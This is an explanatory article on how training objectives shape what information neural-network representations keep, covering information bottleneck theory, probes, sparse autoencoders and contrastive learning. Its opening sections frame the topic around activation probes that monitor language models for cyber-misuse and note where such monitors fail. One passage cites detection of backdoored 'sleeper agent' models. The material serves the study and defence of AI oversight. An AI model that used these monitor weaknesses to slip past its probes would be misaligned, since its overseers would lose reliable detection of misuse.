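# How the training objective determines which information internal representations keep

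## Objectives, internal representations and how researchers read them

A neural network turns each input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into a series of internal vectors (lists of numbers), called representations, and computes its output from them. Developers train the network with an algorithm that adjusts its weights over many examples to raise or lower one quantity, the training objective. Nobody specifies which facts about the input the representations should hold. What they hold depends on the objective, the data and the network's design, and machine-learning researchers disagree about how much depends on the objective.

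The disagreement matters in practice because some companies now watch for misuse of their language models by reading the models' internal vectors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes small classifiers that look for cyber-attack requests in the vectors of Google's Gemini, and this work informed the monitors Google has since deployed. The method takes little extra computation because the model already computes the vectors while answering, and it can be accurate. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier that scores every token of a conversation. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a second language model reading the text, with both monitors set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. But developers train the monitored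 models mainly to produce text, so this kind of monitoring can only work if the vectors contain the information it needs in a form that a small classifier can pick up.

### What a representation is

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each, the embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. An attention module brings in information from other positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of its own, works on each position separately. Both parts add their result to the vector they started from:

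h′ = h + attention(h), then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses these scores to pick the next token.

The running sum at each position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a channel through which the layers communicate. Layers add to the stream without overwriting it, so whatever one layer adds stays there until another layer cancels it. The paper reports hints that some components do cancel earlier contributions, by adding their negative. Space in the stream is scarce because it has only a few hundred dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, while a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. This limited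 width favours removing information that no later layer needs, even though addition preserves it by default.

The individual numbers in the stream have no special meaning, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the matrices around it to match would not change what the model does. Researchers therefore look for directions in the space, and they must specify the layer and token position. For instance, in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) read layer 31 of the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B, which they chose by trying different layers.

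### Three families of objective

Contrastive learning trains encoders on matched pairs. Image-and-text encoders such as OpenAI's CLIP use photographs and their captions, and training moves each photograph's vector towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. This objective only requires vectors that distinguish the matching caption from the others, and the encoder never has to write a caption or reconstruct the picture. Encoding a detail that no caption mentions, such as the number of leaves on a background tree, therefore does little to reduce the training loss.

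Next-token prediction trains a model to predict each token of a text from the tokens before it. This produces a base model, the starting point for today's chat assistants. A text can continue in many ways, and almost any fact about its beginning may help predict some later word, so far more of the input is useful for this objective.

Reward tuning has a base model write whole answers, then changes its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from human preferences, from a reward model trained to imitate those preferences, or from an automatic checker, such as a program that tests the model's code. Chat assistants and reasoning models are reward-tuned. The score is often a single number for a long answer, which provides much less information than a correct token at every position. Reward tuning also acts on vectors that next-token prediction has already shaped,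 and it may change what those vectors hold or only how the model uses them.

### Entropy, mutual information and a limit on later layers

Information theory gives "holding information" an exact meaning. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where the sum runs over the possible values of X. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, since a guess of heads is usually right. Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about one variable that comes from learning another:

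I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z)

Here H(X|Z) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Z is known. Suppose a friend reports the result of a fair coin toss but gets it wrong one time in ten. The toss has 1 bit of uncertainty before the report and 0.47 bits after it, so the report carries 0.53 bits of information about the toss.

If the friend passes the report on to a second friend, who also garbles one message in ten, the second-hand report is wrong 18% of the time and carries 0.32 bits. If the second friend has only the first report to work from, the second-hand report cannot carry more than 0.53 bits, however the second friend processes it. This limit follows from the data-processing inequality. If W depends on X only through Z, then I(X;W) ≤ I(X;Z).

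In a network, each layer works only from the layer before it. Once a fact about the input is missing from all the vectors at one layer, no later layer can recover it, and neither can a monitor that reads a later layer. The vector at a single position can still gain information when attention brings it in from elsewhere in the text. Later layers also often make a fact easier to read, even though they add no information about it.

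The same limit applies to the last steps, from final vector to scores to chosen answer. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small example in which the correct label is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The model always gives label 0 a score of 0, and it gives label 1 a score of −2 when the correct label is 0 and −1 when it is 1. Label 0 always scores higher, so the model always answers 0. Its answer therefore carries no information about the correct label, even though label 1's score identifies the correct label exactly.

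Something similar happens in real models. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed computer-drawn scenes to three models that take both images and text, and asked yes-or-no questions about whether a particular object was present. In one of them, Qwen3-VL-8B, a simple classifier on the best layer of the residual stream recovered the object's colour with 85% accuracy, compared with 12% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 14% when only the scores for "yes" and "no" were used. The same pattern held for the number of other objects in the scene, which no question asked about. The average error was 0.60 from the stream and 1.78 from the two scores, compared with a baseline of 2.00. But when the researchers used as many of the top scores as the model has layers, accuracy for colour was 84%. A one-word answer is therefore poor evidence that the network no longer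 holds information about the rest of the scene.

### Probes and AUC

The classifiers in these studies are probes. To train one, researchers collect inputs with known labels, run them through the network, and save the vectors at a chosen layer. The network itself stays fixed. They then fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that

σ(w·h + b)

comes out near 1 for inputs that have the property and near 0 for the rest, where h is the saved vector and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Finally they test the probe on inputs it has not met. This is a linear probe, and w amounts to a direction in the space of representations. In their simplest version Kramár and colleagues average w·h over all the tokens of a prompt. Other probes are more elaborate: the one that Alfano and colleagues built has about 350,000 adjustable numbers and carries a memory of earlier tokens.

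A more complex probe is not always better at showing what a vector holds. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, warn that a flexible enough probe may compute a property itself instead of reading it from the vector, or may fit noise. One check is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and measure how much better it performs on the real ones.

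Researchers often report a probe's quality as AUC, also written AUROC, which is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. If a probe scores two harmful messages 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones 0.6 and 0.1, the harmful message scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

AUC summarizes performance across all alarm thresholds, but a deployed monitor uses one threshold, and its performance there can be very different. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect conversations where a model's output could lead to serious harm. Their best probe had an average AUC above 0.95 on their development data. At a threshold where 1% of low-stakes conversations triggered an alarm, it caught only 43% of high-stakes ones, while the best language-model monitor they tried caught 55%. In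 a million conversations, a thousand of them high-stakes, the probe would catch 430 and raise about 10,000 false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend using probes as a first filter, followed by a check that uses more compute.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe tests for one property that somebody chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, and researchers use it to find out which properties are there to test for. It is a small network that rebuilds the vectors of a larger one from a long list of directions, a feature dictionary, while using only a few entries at a time. Given a vector h, its first half computes a list of activations z, several times longer than h and mostly zero. Its second half adds up the matching directions, the columns of a matrix D, to get Dz. Training minimises

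‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

averaged over a large body of text. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second is the sum of the sizes of the activations, and it pushes most of them to zero, with λ setting how hard. Developers usually fix the length of each direction as well, since training could otherwise shrink the activations and stretch the directions to make up for it, with no gain in sparsity. To learn what an entry stands for, researchers look at the inputs that activate it most.

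These dictionaries are useful but not definitive. Barez and colleagues report that two dictionaries trained on the same data, differing only in their random starting point, often share fewer than half their features. A specific feature can also take over part of a general one. For example, a feature for "starts with S" can fail to activate on the word "short" because "short" has its own feature. The vectors may also contain concepts for which a dictionary has no feature.

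### Available is not the same as used

A successful probe shows that information is available in a vector, but the network may not use it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, tested availability and use separately in an image model they had trained to count shapes. The model splits each picture into patches, gives each patch a vector, and takes its final answer from an extra vector called the CLS token. Huang and Chang trained probes to read the count from these vectors. They also copied vectors from the run on one picture into the run on another, a technique called activation patching, to see whether the answer changed. By the middle layers, a probe could read the count from the CLS token with about 90% accuracy, yet swapping that token did not change the answer until the final layers. For patches that contained objects, probes recovered little in the middle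 layers, but swapping the vectors changed the answer. In the final layers, probes read these patches well, but swapping them had no effect. The study shows that a network can hold information it doesn't use, and use information that probes read poorly, but one small model on an artificial task is little evidence of how common this is.

Language models show a similar gap. In one test setting of *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the final layer identified the right answer in 73.9% of the trials where the model had answered incorrectly. A probe can also succeed by detecting something other than its target. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that a probe for grammatical category may be detecting which word it is, since most words belong mainly to one category.

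For a monitor, it can be enough that information is available in the model's representations. Barez and colleagues cite a test on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. A simple linear detector distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones with an AUC above 0.99, although the examples used to build it contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. The detector needed only a dependable difference between the vectors, but a probe that relies on a correlated property will fail where the correlation breaks. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

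### Present, readable, and three views of what training keeps

A vector can also contain information that a given method can't read. For example, a vector might record two coin flips, each as +1 for heads and −1 for tails. The vector determines whether the coins match, so it holds the full 1 bit of information about that fact. But no weighted sum of the two numbers separates the matching cases from the others, so a linear probe fails where a probe with one hidden layer succeeds. Mutual information measures what an ideal reader could extract with unlimited data and computing power. Any actual probe has less of both, so its failure is weak evidence that the information is gone.

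Researchers disagree about how far the training objective determines what a representation keeps. On one view, training preserves what the target requires and discards the rest, an idea formalized by information bottleneck theory. If so, a monitor that reads a contrastive encoder may be looking for something that training removed. This view is harder to apply to language models because, as Fedzechkina and colleagues note, a general-purpose model has to serve many targets that nobody can list in advance. On a second view, almost nothing is lost, because wide vectors and additive layers carry nearly the whole input forward, and the objective mainly affects how easily each fact can be read. On a third view, capable models converge on similar representations whatever their objective, so a finding about one model should largely hold for another. Barez and colleagues find good evidence that similar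 computations recur across models, but weaker evidence that the vectors themselves become alike.

Experiments can address several questions on which these views differ. Does information that the objective does not need disappear, or only become harder to read? Do encoders with different objectives represent the same facts, and in the same arrangement? Does reward tuning change the information in a base model's vectors? Does a probe or feature dictionary from one model still work on a model trained differently?

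## The view that the objective selects what is kept

The claim that training keeps what the target requires and discards the rest has an exact mathematical form, which comes from work on compression. In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) studied how to shorten a signal when some loss is acceptable. A speech recording, for example, carries far more bits than a transcript of its words, so an engineer who needs only the words can discard most of those bits, while one who needs to identify the speaker has to keep other features. Earlier compression theory required the engineer to choose what to keep by specifying in advance how bad each kind of error would be. Tishby and colleagues proposed specifying a second variable instead, such as the transcript or the speaker's identity, and defined the relevant information as whatever the signal contains about that variable.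 All other information can be discarded.

In a network trained on labelled examples, the second variable is the training target. Two encoders trained on the same recordings, one to transcribe speech and the other to recognise speakers, should therefore keep different information.

### The information bottleneck

Let X be the input, Y the target and Z the representation. The information bottleneck is the problem of finding the encoder that minimises

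I(X;Z) − βI(Z;Y)

The first term penalizes each bit that the representation carries about the input, and the second rewards each bit it carries about the target. One bit about the target offsets β bits about the input. At β = 0 only the penalty remains, so the best encoder maps every input to the same point. As β grows, the encoder can keep finer detail.

Tishby and colleagues also derived the form of the best encoder. It assigns input x to code z with a probability proportional to

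p(z) · exp(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z)])

Here p(y|x) is the prediction of the target from the input, and p(y|z) is the prediction from the code. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two predictions are and equals zero when they agree. The input enters this formula only through p(y|x), so the encoder treats two inputs identically if they give the same prediction of the target, and Z contains no information about which of the two was encoded.

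### Sufficiency, minimality and a three-bit message

A representation is sufficient if it keeps everything in the input that bears on the target:

I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y)

An exact copy of the input is always sufficient, so sufficiency alone doesn't determine what an encoder discards. A minimal representation is a sufficient one with the smallest possible I(X;Z), and it can be computed from any other sufficient representation. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, explain that exact sufficiency is often too strict for real data. The bottleneck relaxes this requirement by using a finite β, which lets the encoder give up some information about the target to get a shorter code.

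A small example shows the difference between the two ideas. Suppose a message has three independent features, each with two equally likely values: subject (work or personal), tone (friendly or hostile) and urgency (urgent or not). The message then holds 3 bits of information. The table shows how many bits each of four encoders keeps.

| The encoder keeps | About the message | About the subject | About subject and tone together |
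|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Subject | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Subject and tone | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| All three features | 3 | 1 | 2 |

If the target depends only on the subject, the minimal encoder keeps 1 of the 3 bits. With β = 2, its bottleneck score, where lower is better, is 1 − 2 = −1. Keeping nothing or keeping both subject and tone would score 0, and keeping everything would score 1. If the target depends on both subject and tone, the minimal encoder keeps 2 bits.

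Ordinary training, however, measures only how good the predictions are, not this score, and an encoder that keeps all three features predicts the subject exactly as well as one that keeps the subject alone. The target therefore sets the minimum that the encoder must keep, and only some further pressure towards compression can limit what it keeps beyond that. Both encoders score perfectly on the training task, but a monitor that needs to know whether messages are urgent can get that bit of information only from the encoder that keeps all three features.

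Developers can supply the pressure deliberately. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy describe the deep variational information bottleneck, in which the encoder produces a small cloud of possible vectors for each input instead of a single vector. Training adds a penalty that grows as the clouds become easier to tell apart. In one experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the encoder had to describe each image with only two numbers. At a moderate penalty, the clouds for different images of the same digit overlapped heavily, but those for different digits stayed apart. It was therefore hard to tell from the two numbers which image had gone in, but the network still misread only 3.44% of test images. A stronger penalty made the clouds for different digits overlap too. A real network can therefore select information in the way the theory describes, at least when the developer adds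 a penalty for this purpose.

### The claim that ordinary training compresses

Most developers add no such penalty, so the case for selection needs a source of compression in ordinary training. *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Tishby and Zaslavsky, 2015) argues that networks should compress because they learn from a limited number of examples, n, and have to work on new ones. The paper cites a bound on how far the information about the target measured on the training examples can exceed its true value. The bound grows in proportion to K/√n, where K is roughly 2 to the power I(X;Z). Each extra bit kept about the input doubles K, so restoring the same guarantee takes four times as many examples. In the three-bit case, an encoder that keeps everything would need 16 times as many examples as one that keeps only the subject.

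This is a worst-case bound, and a network can do much better than it guarantees. Tishby and Zaslavsky nevertheless concluded that compression is necessary for generalisation, or good performance on new inputs. They saw no reason to believe current training algorithms would reach the optimal point, and they called for new algorithms to bring networks closer to it.

In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) made the much bolder claim that standard training compresses representations on its own, in a distinct second phase. They used an artificial task small enough to list every possible input, with 4,096 patterns of 12 binary digits. The label depended only on which of 64 groups a pattern belonged to, so at most 6 of the 12 bits mattered. They trained 50 networks from different random starting points, each with layers that narrowed from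 12 neurons to 2.

To estimate information, they divided each neuron's output range, from −1 to 1, into 30 equal bins and replaced each output with its bin number. This let them count how often each combination of bins occurred with each input and each label. They plotted each layer as a point on what they called the information plane, with I(X;Z) on the horizontal axis and I(Z;Y) on the vertical.

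For the first few hundred epochs, or passes through the training data, the points rose as the layers gained information about the label. Then, for the much longer remainder of training, they drifted left as the layers lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this second part the compression phase. By the end, the layers lay very close to the theoretical optimum for some value of β. But in networks trained on only 5% of the patterns, compression also removed information about the label.

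Their explanation relied on noise in the training algorithm. Stochastic gradient descent computes each change to the weights from a small batch of examples, so each change has a consistent part and a part that varies randomly between batches. Early in training the consistent part was much larger. The random part became larger at around epoch 350, about when the points turned left. From then on, they argued, the weights wander almost at random among settings that keep the training error low, and this blurs distinctions that the label does not depend on. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy point out that the paper does not rigorously derive this last step. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby found the same change in the gradients of a network trained on MNIST, but did not measure the information in that network.

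If the account were right in general, it would provide the missing upper limit on the information a representation keeps. Any network trained for long enough would approach a minimal representation, and anyone who reused it for another task would find little information beyond what the original target required.

### Compression that depends on the activation function

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reran the experiment with the original code and obtained the same two phases. They then changed one component, replacing the neurons' tanh function with ReLU, which is more common in practice. Tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, while ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With ReLU, the compression phase disappeared, and estimated information about the input rose throughout training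 in every ReLU layer. Larger networks trained on MNIST showed the same contrast between tanh and ReLU, even with a different method of estimating information.

The reason is that tanh squeezes large values into the same bin. For example, if a neuron multiplies its input by a weight of 0.5 and applies tanh, inputs of 1 and 2 give outputs of 0.46 and 0.76, which fall into different bins. With a weight of 5, the outputs are 0.9999 and almost exactly 1, which fall into the same bin. Weights tend to grow during training, so more outputs fall into the two end bins and the estimate drops towards 1 bit. ReLU has no upper limit, so its positive outputs keep spreading out as the weights grow.

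Saxe and colleagues also tested the proposed cause of compression by training networks with updates computed from the whole training set, which removes the random variation between batches. The tanh networks compressed just as much. The shift from consistent to noisy gradients also appeared in networks that did not compress, so it cannot be the cause of compression.

Compression was not reliably linked to generalisation either. A tanh network trained on only 30% of the patterns compressed but did badly on new ones. Simple linear networks, for which Saxe and colleagues could calculate the information exactly after assuming a little noise, generalised well without compressing. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications to Deep Learning* (Alomrani, 2021) adds the example of invertible networks, which lose no information because their design guarantees that the input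 can be reconstructed from any layer. These networks have still matched the best results on real benchmarks. Good performance therefore does not require an encoder to discard information, and a developer cannot infer from a model's success that irrelevant facts have been removed.

### What the estimates measured

A more basic objection is that in a standard network with a function such as tanh, the quantity on the horizontal axis, I(X;Z), stays constant throughout training. The network is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same vector, and two different inputs almost never give exactly the same vector at any layer, however narrow. A reader with unlimited precision could therefore identify the input from the vector alone. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) concludes that I(X;Z) equals the entropy of the list if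 the inputs come from a finite list, and is infinite if they vary continuously. In the experiment with 4,096 equally likely patterns, the true value was 12 bits at every layer and every epoch, so there was no compression to find.

The falling curves must then have come from the bins. Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the measurement with bins of several sizes and got very different curves. With extremely fine bins, the estimate stayed near 12 bits for almost all of training. They showed that coarser bins instead measure how tightly the vectors cluster. As training proceeds, the representations of inputs with the same label move closer together, so more of them share a bin and the estimate drops.

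Clustering can change how easily information can be read from the vectors. In the three-bit example, a network trained to predict the subject might place all work messages close together, with urgent and non-urgent ones a tiny distance apart. The urgency bit would still be present, but recovering it would require high precision. Binned estimates are therefore better evidence of what information can be read at the resolution of the bins than of what information training has removed.

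Goldfeld and colleagues also built networks in which true compression is possible. They added a small amount of random noise to the output of every hidden neuron, during and after training, so that vectors lying close together become indistinguishable. On MNIST, networks with a noise level of 0.05 made about 50 errors on the validation images, the same as networks without noise, while a level of 0.5 raised the number to about 2,200. In the noisy networks, I(X;Z) fell during training in some cases but not all, and both its falls and its rises followed the degree of clustering.

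Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had partly anticipated this criticism in 2017. They acknowledged that mutual information is not very informative about deterministic functions and proposed adding a small amount of noise, which is why they treated the neurons' outputs as probabilities. This answer has some force, since anything that reads a representation in practice has limited precision. Saxe and colleagues object that neither the bins nor the noise were part of the networks under study. The researcher chooses the bin size or noise level, the result depends on that choice, and two networks that compute the same function can receive different scores.

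Saxe and colleagues presented a first version of their critique at a conference in 2018, but Tishby's (2018) slides for a tutorial that September still listed the convergence of layers to the bottleneck optimum among the main results. Others defended compression with new ways of estimating it. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020), a review of these experiments, cites "Adaptive estimators show information compression in deep neural networks". A better estimator can address the complaint that fixed bins favour tanh, but not the objection from Goldfeld and colleagues, because the quantity being estimated does not change in a deterministic network of this kind.

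One of the critics' experiments supports a narrower version of the selection view. Saxe and colleagues trained a network on inputs with some dimensions that were relevant to the task and others that were not. When they assumed noise in the measurement, the hidden layer's total information about the input rose during training, but its information about the irrelevant dimensions fell. This decline happened while the network was learning the task, with no separate compression phase afterwards, and measuring only total information would not have revealed it. Training can weaken irrelevant information relative to the noise even where the two-phase account fails, so it makes more sense to ask what happens to particular facts than whether a network compresses overall.

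### Language models during pretraining

These experiments used small classifiers, and the binning method needs too much memory for a large language model. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) measured the same two quantities in language models with a method that needs less memory. They argue that pretraining, the stage of next-token prediction that produces a base model, is a form of lossy compression. On this account, language models leave out information that does not help them predict, much as MP3 files leave out frequencies that people cannot hear.

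Their soft-entropy estimator works in these steps:

1. Scale every representation to length 1, so that only its direction remains.
2. Pick 100 random directions in the same space as reference points.
3. Compute the cosine between the representation and each reference point, and turn the 100 results into weights that sum to 1, with the nearest points receiving the most weight.
4. Average these weights over all the tokens in a sample of text, which gives one distribution over the 100 points for each layer.
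5. Compute the entropy of that distribution, divide it by its largest possible value, and average over layers.

The result is a number between 0 and 1 that is high when the representations point in many directions and low when they cluster together. Conklin and colleagues get mutual information by repeating the calculation for each value of a label and subtracting the weighted average from the overall figure. The more that knowing the label narrows down the directions, the more information the representations carry about it.

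The labels stand in for the input and the target. Ideally the input label would be the entire preceding text, but most long passages occur only once, so there would be nothing to average. Conklin and colleagues therefore use n-grams, here runs of one to four tokens. In the sentence "the cat sat on the mat", the one-token labels for the vector at "sat" are "sat" as input and "on" as target. The two-token labels are "cat sat" and "on the". Most of their estimates come from 10,000 samples of C4, a large collection of web text.

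They call information about the input label complexity and information about the target label expressivity, and they divide the second by the first:

optimality = I(Z;Y) / I(X;Z)

A value of 1 would mean that every bit the model keeps about the recent text is also a bit about what comes next.

The main subject was OLMo2, a family of open models whose developers also released copies saved during training. In the version with 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights), complexity and expressivity both rose early in training. Then, as next-token prediction began to improve more slowly, complexity fell and the model moved towards the line where the two are equal. Expressivity then held steady with one-token labels but fell with three- or four-token labels. Conklin and colleagues suggest that over longer stretches the preceding and following text are so alike that a model can hardly compress one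 without the other. The general pattern also appeared with other text samples, with half as many reference points, and in the 32-billion-parameter model.

The 1-billion-parameter model did not approach the line. After the early expansion, it oscillated and moved slowly away. A 1.7-billion-parameter model from another family, SmolLM2, also failed to approach the line. Conklin and colleagues propose that a model needs a certain size to compress data of a given complexity. Size alone does not explain the results from a third family, Pythia, in which the 1.4-billion-parameter model compressed while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still expanding late in training. Conklin and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of training text, about 300 billion tokens compared with 4 trillion for the smallest OLMo2 model. All these models had the same next-token objective, so how far a model compresses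 also depends on its size and the amount of training data.

Conklin and colleagues then compared measures of the representations in 47 finished models from six families with the models' average scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. With one-token labels, the rank correlation between optimality and benchmark score was 0.52. Lower complexity also went with better scores (−0.38), while expressivity alone showed no clear relation (0.08). Information about which answers people prefer correlated more strongly with the scores than optimality did, at 0.76. Optimality had a correlation of only 0.07 with scores on the benchmark that tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as a word limit.

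A correlation of 0.52 is substantial for a measure that uses ordinary web text and none of the benchmark questions, but it leaves most of the variation in the rankings unexplained. It also does not show that compression causes good performance, because better models tend to differ in size, data and training method, any of which could affect both.

### How far the language-model results go

Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that the line they use as a bound is looser than the true bottleneck curve. The line follows from the data-processing inequality, by which a representation computed from the input cannot hold more information about the target than about the input. When the target is partly unpredictable, even a perfect encoder falls short of the line. Suppose again that only the subject of the three-bit message matters, but that the target label is wrong one time in ten. The smallest sufficient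 encoder keeps 1 bit about the message but only 0.53 bits about the label, so its optimality is 0.53.

The ratio can also rise merely because a model keeps less. Suppose another encoder records the subject with its own error rate of one in ten. It holds 0.53 bits about the message and 0.32 about the label, for a ratio of 0.60. Both encoders lie on the true bottleneck curve and differ only in how much they keep. Measured optimality may therefore rise because a model has become more efficient, or because it has moved along the curve and stores less. Conklin and colleagues could not calculate the true curve for vocabularies above about 50,000 tokens, so they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

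A second difficulty is that the estimator, like binning, measures how vectors cluster at a limited resolution. Language models also compute their representations deterministically, and 100 reference points describe a space with thousands of dimensions only coarsely. Conklin and colleagues claim that their estimate allows comparison between models on the same text, not that it gives the true entropy of the representations. A fact stored as small differences along one direction might barely affect the estimate, yet a probe trained to find that direction could still recover the fact.

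The short labels limit the conclusion most. A fall in one-token complexity means that the identity of the current token explains less of where its vector points. This can happen because the model has discarded information about the token, or because it has added information about the context, so that the vectors for "bank" in a story about rivers and in a story about loans move apart. The study contains evidence for the second process, since better models devoted a smaller share of their representations to the current token and a larger share to the two, three or four tokens leading up to it. The vectors may therefore hold more information about the text as a whole even as the measured complexity falls. Recognizing that a user is planning a cyber-attack may require hundreds of tokens of context, so labels of at most four tokens cannot show whether pretraining keeps that information.

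## What contrastive, next-token and reward objectives each require

If the training target sets the minimum an encoder must keep, objectives can be compared by their targets. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, describe training methods by the version of the data the encoder receives, the target it must help predict, and the loss that scores the prediction. The target is the other half of the matched pair in contrastive learning and the next token in next-token prediction. Reward tuning fits this scheme less well because the score depends on answers the model itself writes.

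### InfoNCE and its bound

The usual contrastive loss is InfoNCE. Each training step takes an input v₁, such as a photograph, together with N candidates: its true match v₂, such as its caption, and N − 1 captions of other photographs, known as negatives. The loss is

L = −E log [ exp(s(v₁,v₂)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(v₁,vⱼ)/τ) ]

where s is the similarity between the two encoded vectors and the sum runs over all N candidates. The constant τ, the temperature, controls how much the most similar candidates dominate the sum. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the true match. With four candidates and no useful information, this probability is 1/4 and the loss is 2 bits. If the model always picks the right caption with certainty, the loss is zero.

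Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, use a bound that connects this loss to mutual information:

I(v₁;v₂) ≥ log N − L

A contrastive loss of 0.5 bits with four candidates means that photographs and captions share at least 1.5 bits of information. Because the scores depend only on the encoded vectors, the photograph's vector must also keep at least 1.5 bits about the caption.

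By Bayes' rule, the ideal score of a candidate caption depends on the ratio p(v₂|v₁)/p(v₂), which measures how much more likely the caption v₂ is for the photograph v₁ than for a random one. If two photographs give the same ratio for every possible caption, an encoder can map both to the same vector without increasing the contrastive loss.

The bound cannot exceed log N bits, where N is the number of candidates. With 1,024 candidates, even a perfect loss guarantees only 10 bits of shared information. If an encoder sorts photographs and captions into about a million equally common types, which takes 20 bits, only about one photograph in a thousand will have a wrong caption of its own type among the candidates. The loss could then be close to zero even if photographs and captions shared hundreds more bits that the encoder discarded.

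### The choice of matched pairs

The target is whatever the two halves of a pair have in common, so the developer determines what information the encoder needs by choosing the pairs. A pair can be two crops of one photograph, two of its colour channels, two distorted copies of it, or a video and its soundtrack. In the three-bit message example, suppose the two messages in each pair have the same subject and tone, but their urgency varies at random. The encoder then needs the 2 bits for subject and tone, and urgency doesn't help it find the match.

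Tian and colleagues apply the ideas of sufficiency and minimality to such pairs, treating each half as the target for the other. The best pairs for a later task share exactly the information it requires. Sharing less loses information that the task needs, while sharing more adds irrelevant detail that can harm performance on new inputs.

They tested this by cutting pairs of 64-by-64-pixel patches from high-resolution photographs at varying distances from each other. Neighbouring patches share fine detail such as texture and lighting, while distant ones share little beyond the general scene. After training, they froze each encoder and fitted a linear classifier to recognise objects in two standard image collections. As the distance between patches grew, the estimated shared information fell, while accuracy rose until the offset reached 128 pixels and then fell. Stronger random distortions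 also improved accuracy, up to a point. With well-chosen distortions, a linear classifier on the frozen encoder reached 73.0% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which was then a record for this kind of training.

The best training pairs for one task can be wrong for another. Training an encoder to match morning and evening photographs of the same street would help it recognise places but make it poor at telling the time of day. A monitor that reuses someone else's contrastive encoder therefore depends on pairs chosen for a different purpose.

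This account assumes that training finds a minimal sufficient encoder. An encoder trained with InfoNCE may keep less information than the pairs share, and it may also keep more, because InfoNCE has no penalty for extra information.

### Feature suppression

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) proved in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* that an encoder can reach the lowest possible loss while ignoring a feature that every matched pair shares. In their model, independent features such as colour and shape determine each input, and the encoder maps the input to a vector of length 1, a point on a sphere. The encoder suppresses a feature if changing the feature's value leaves the distribution of vectors unchanged, and distinguishes it if different values always lead to separate regions of the sphere.

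As the number of negatives grows without limit, the InfoNCE loss, minus terms that do not depend on the encoder, approaches

(1/2τ) E‖f(x) − f(x⁺)‖² + E log E exp(f(x⁺)·f(x⁻)/τ)

where x⁺ is the match of x and x⁻ is a random other input. The first term is smallest when matched inputs have identical vectors. The second pushes the vectors of different inputs apart, and with matched inputs together it favours an even spread over the sphere. The theorem assumes that each feature has a uniform distribution on a sphere of the same dimension. For any chosen feature, there is then one encoder that suppresses it and another that distinguishes it, and both reach the minimum.

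This is plausible because an encoder that outputs only colour, or only shape, already gives matched inputs the same vector and spreads all inputs evenly. Adding the other feature cannot improve its loss.

Contrastive training can drop colour or shape, even though the pair shares both, because the scores in the theorem are limited. A sufficient encoder is guaranteed only if the scores can match the ideal ratio for every candidate. In the theorem, the score is the similarity of two unit vectors divided by a fixed temperature τ, so it cannot exceed 1/τ, but the ideal ratio is unlimited for two inputs that share continuous features exactly. One feature is enough to make full use of the limited scores. Once the encoder separates the pairs as well as its scores allow, it needs no more of the information they share, and it never needs unshared information for matching.

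Robinson and colleagues found the same conflict in 33 encoders trained on artificial pictures that varied in colour, shape and texture, with ten values for each. Encoders with a lower loss tended to make colour easier to read with a linear classifier, but shape and texture harder. In a second collection, which placed copies of a handwritten digit over photographs of objects, encoders with a lower loss were better at recognising the digit but worse at recognising the object. A low training loss therefore doesn't show that an encoder holds all the features its pairs share.

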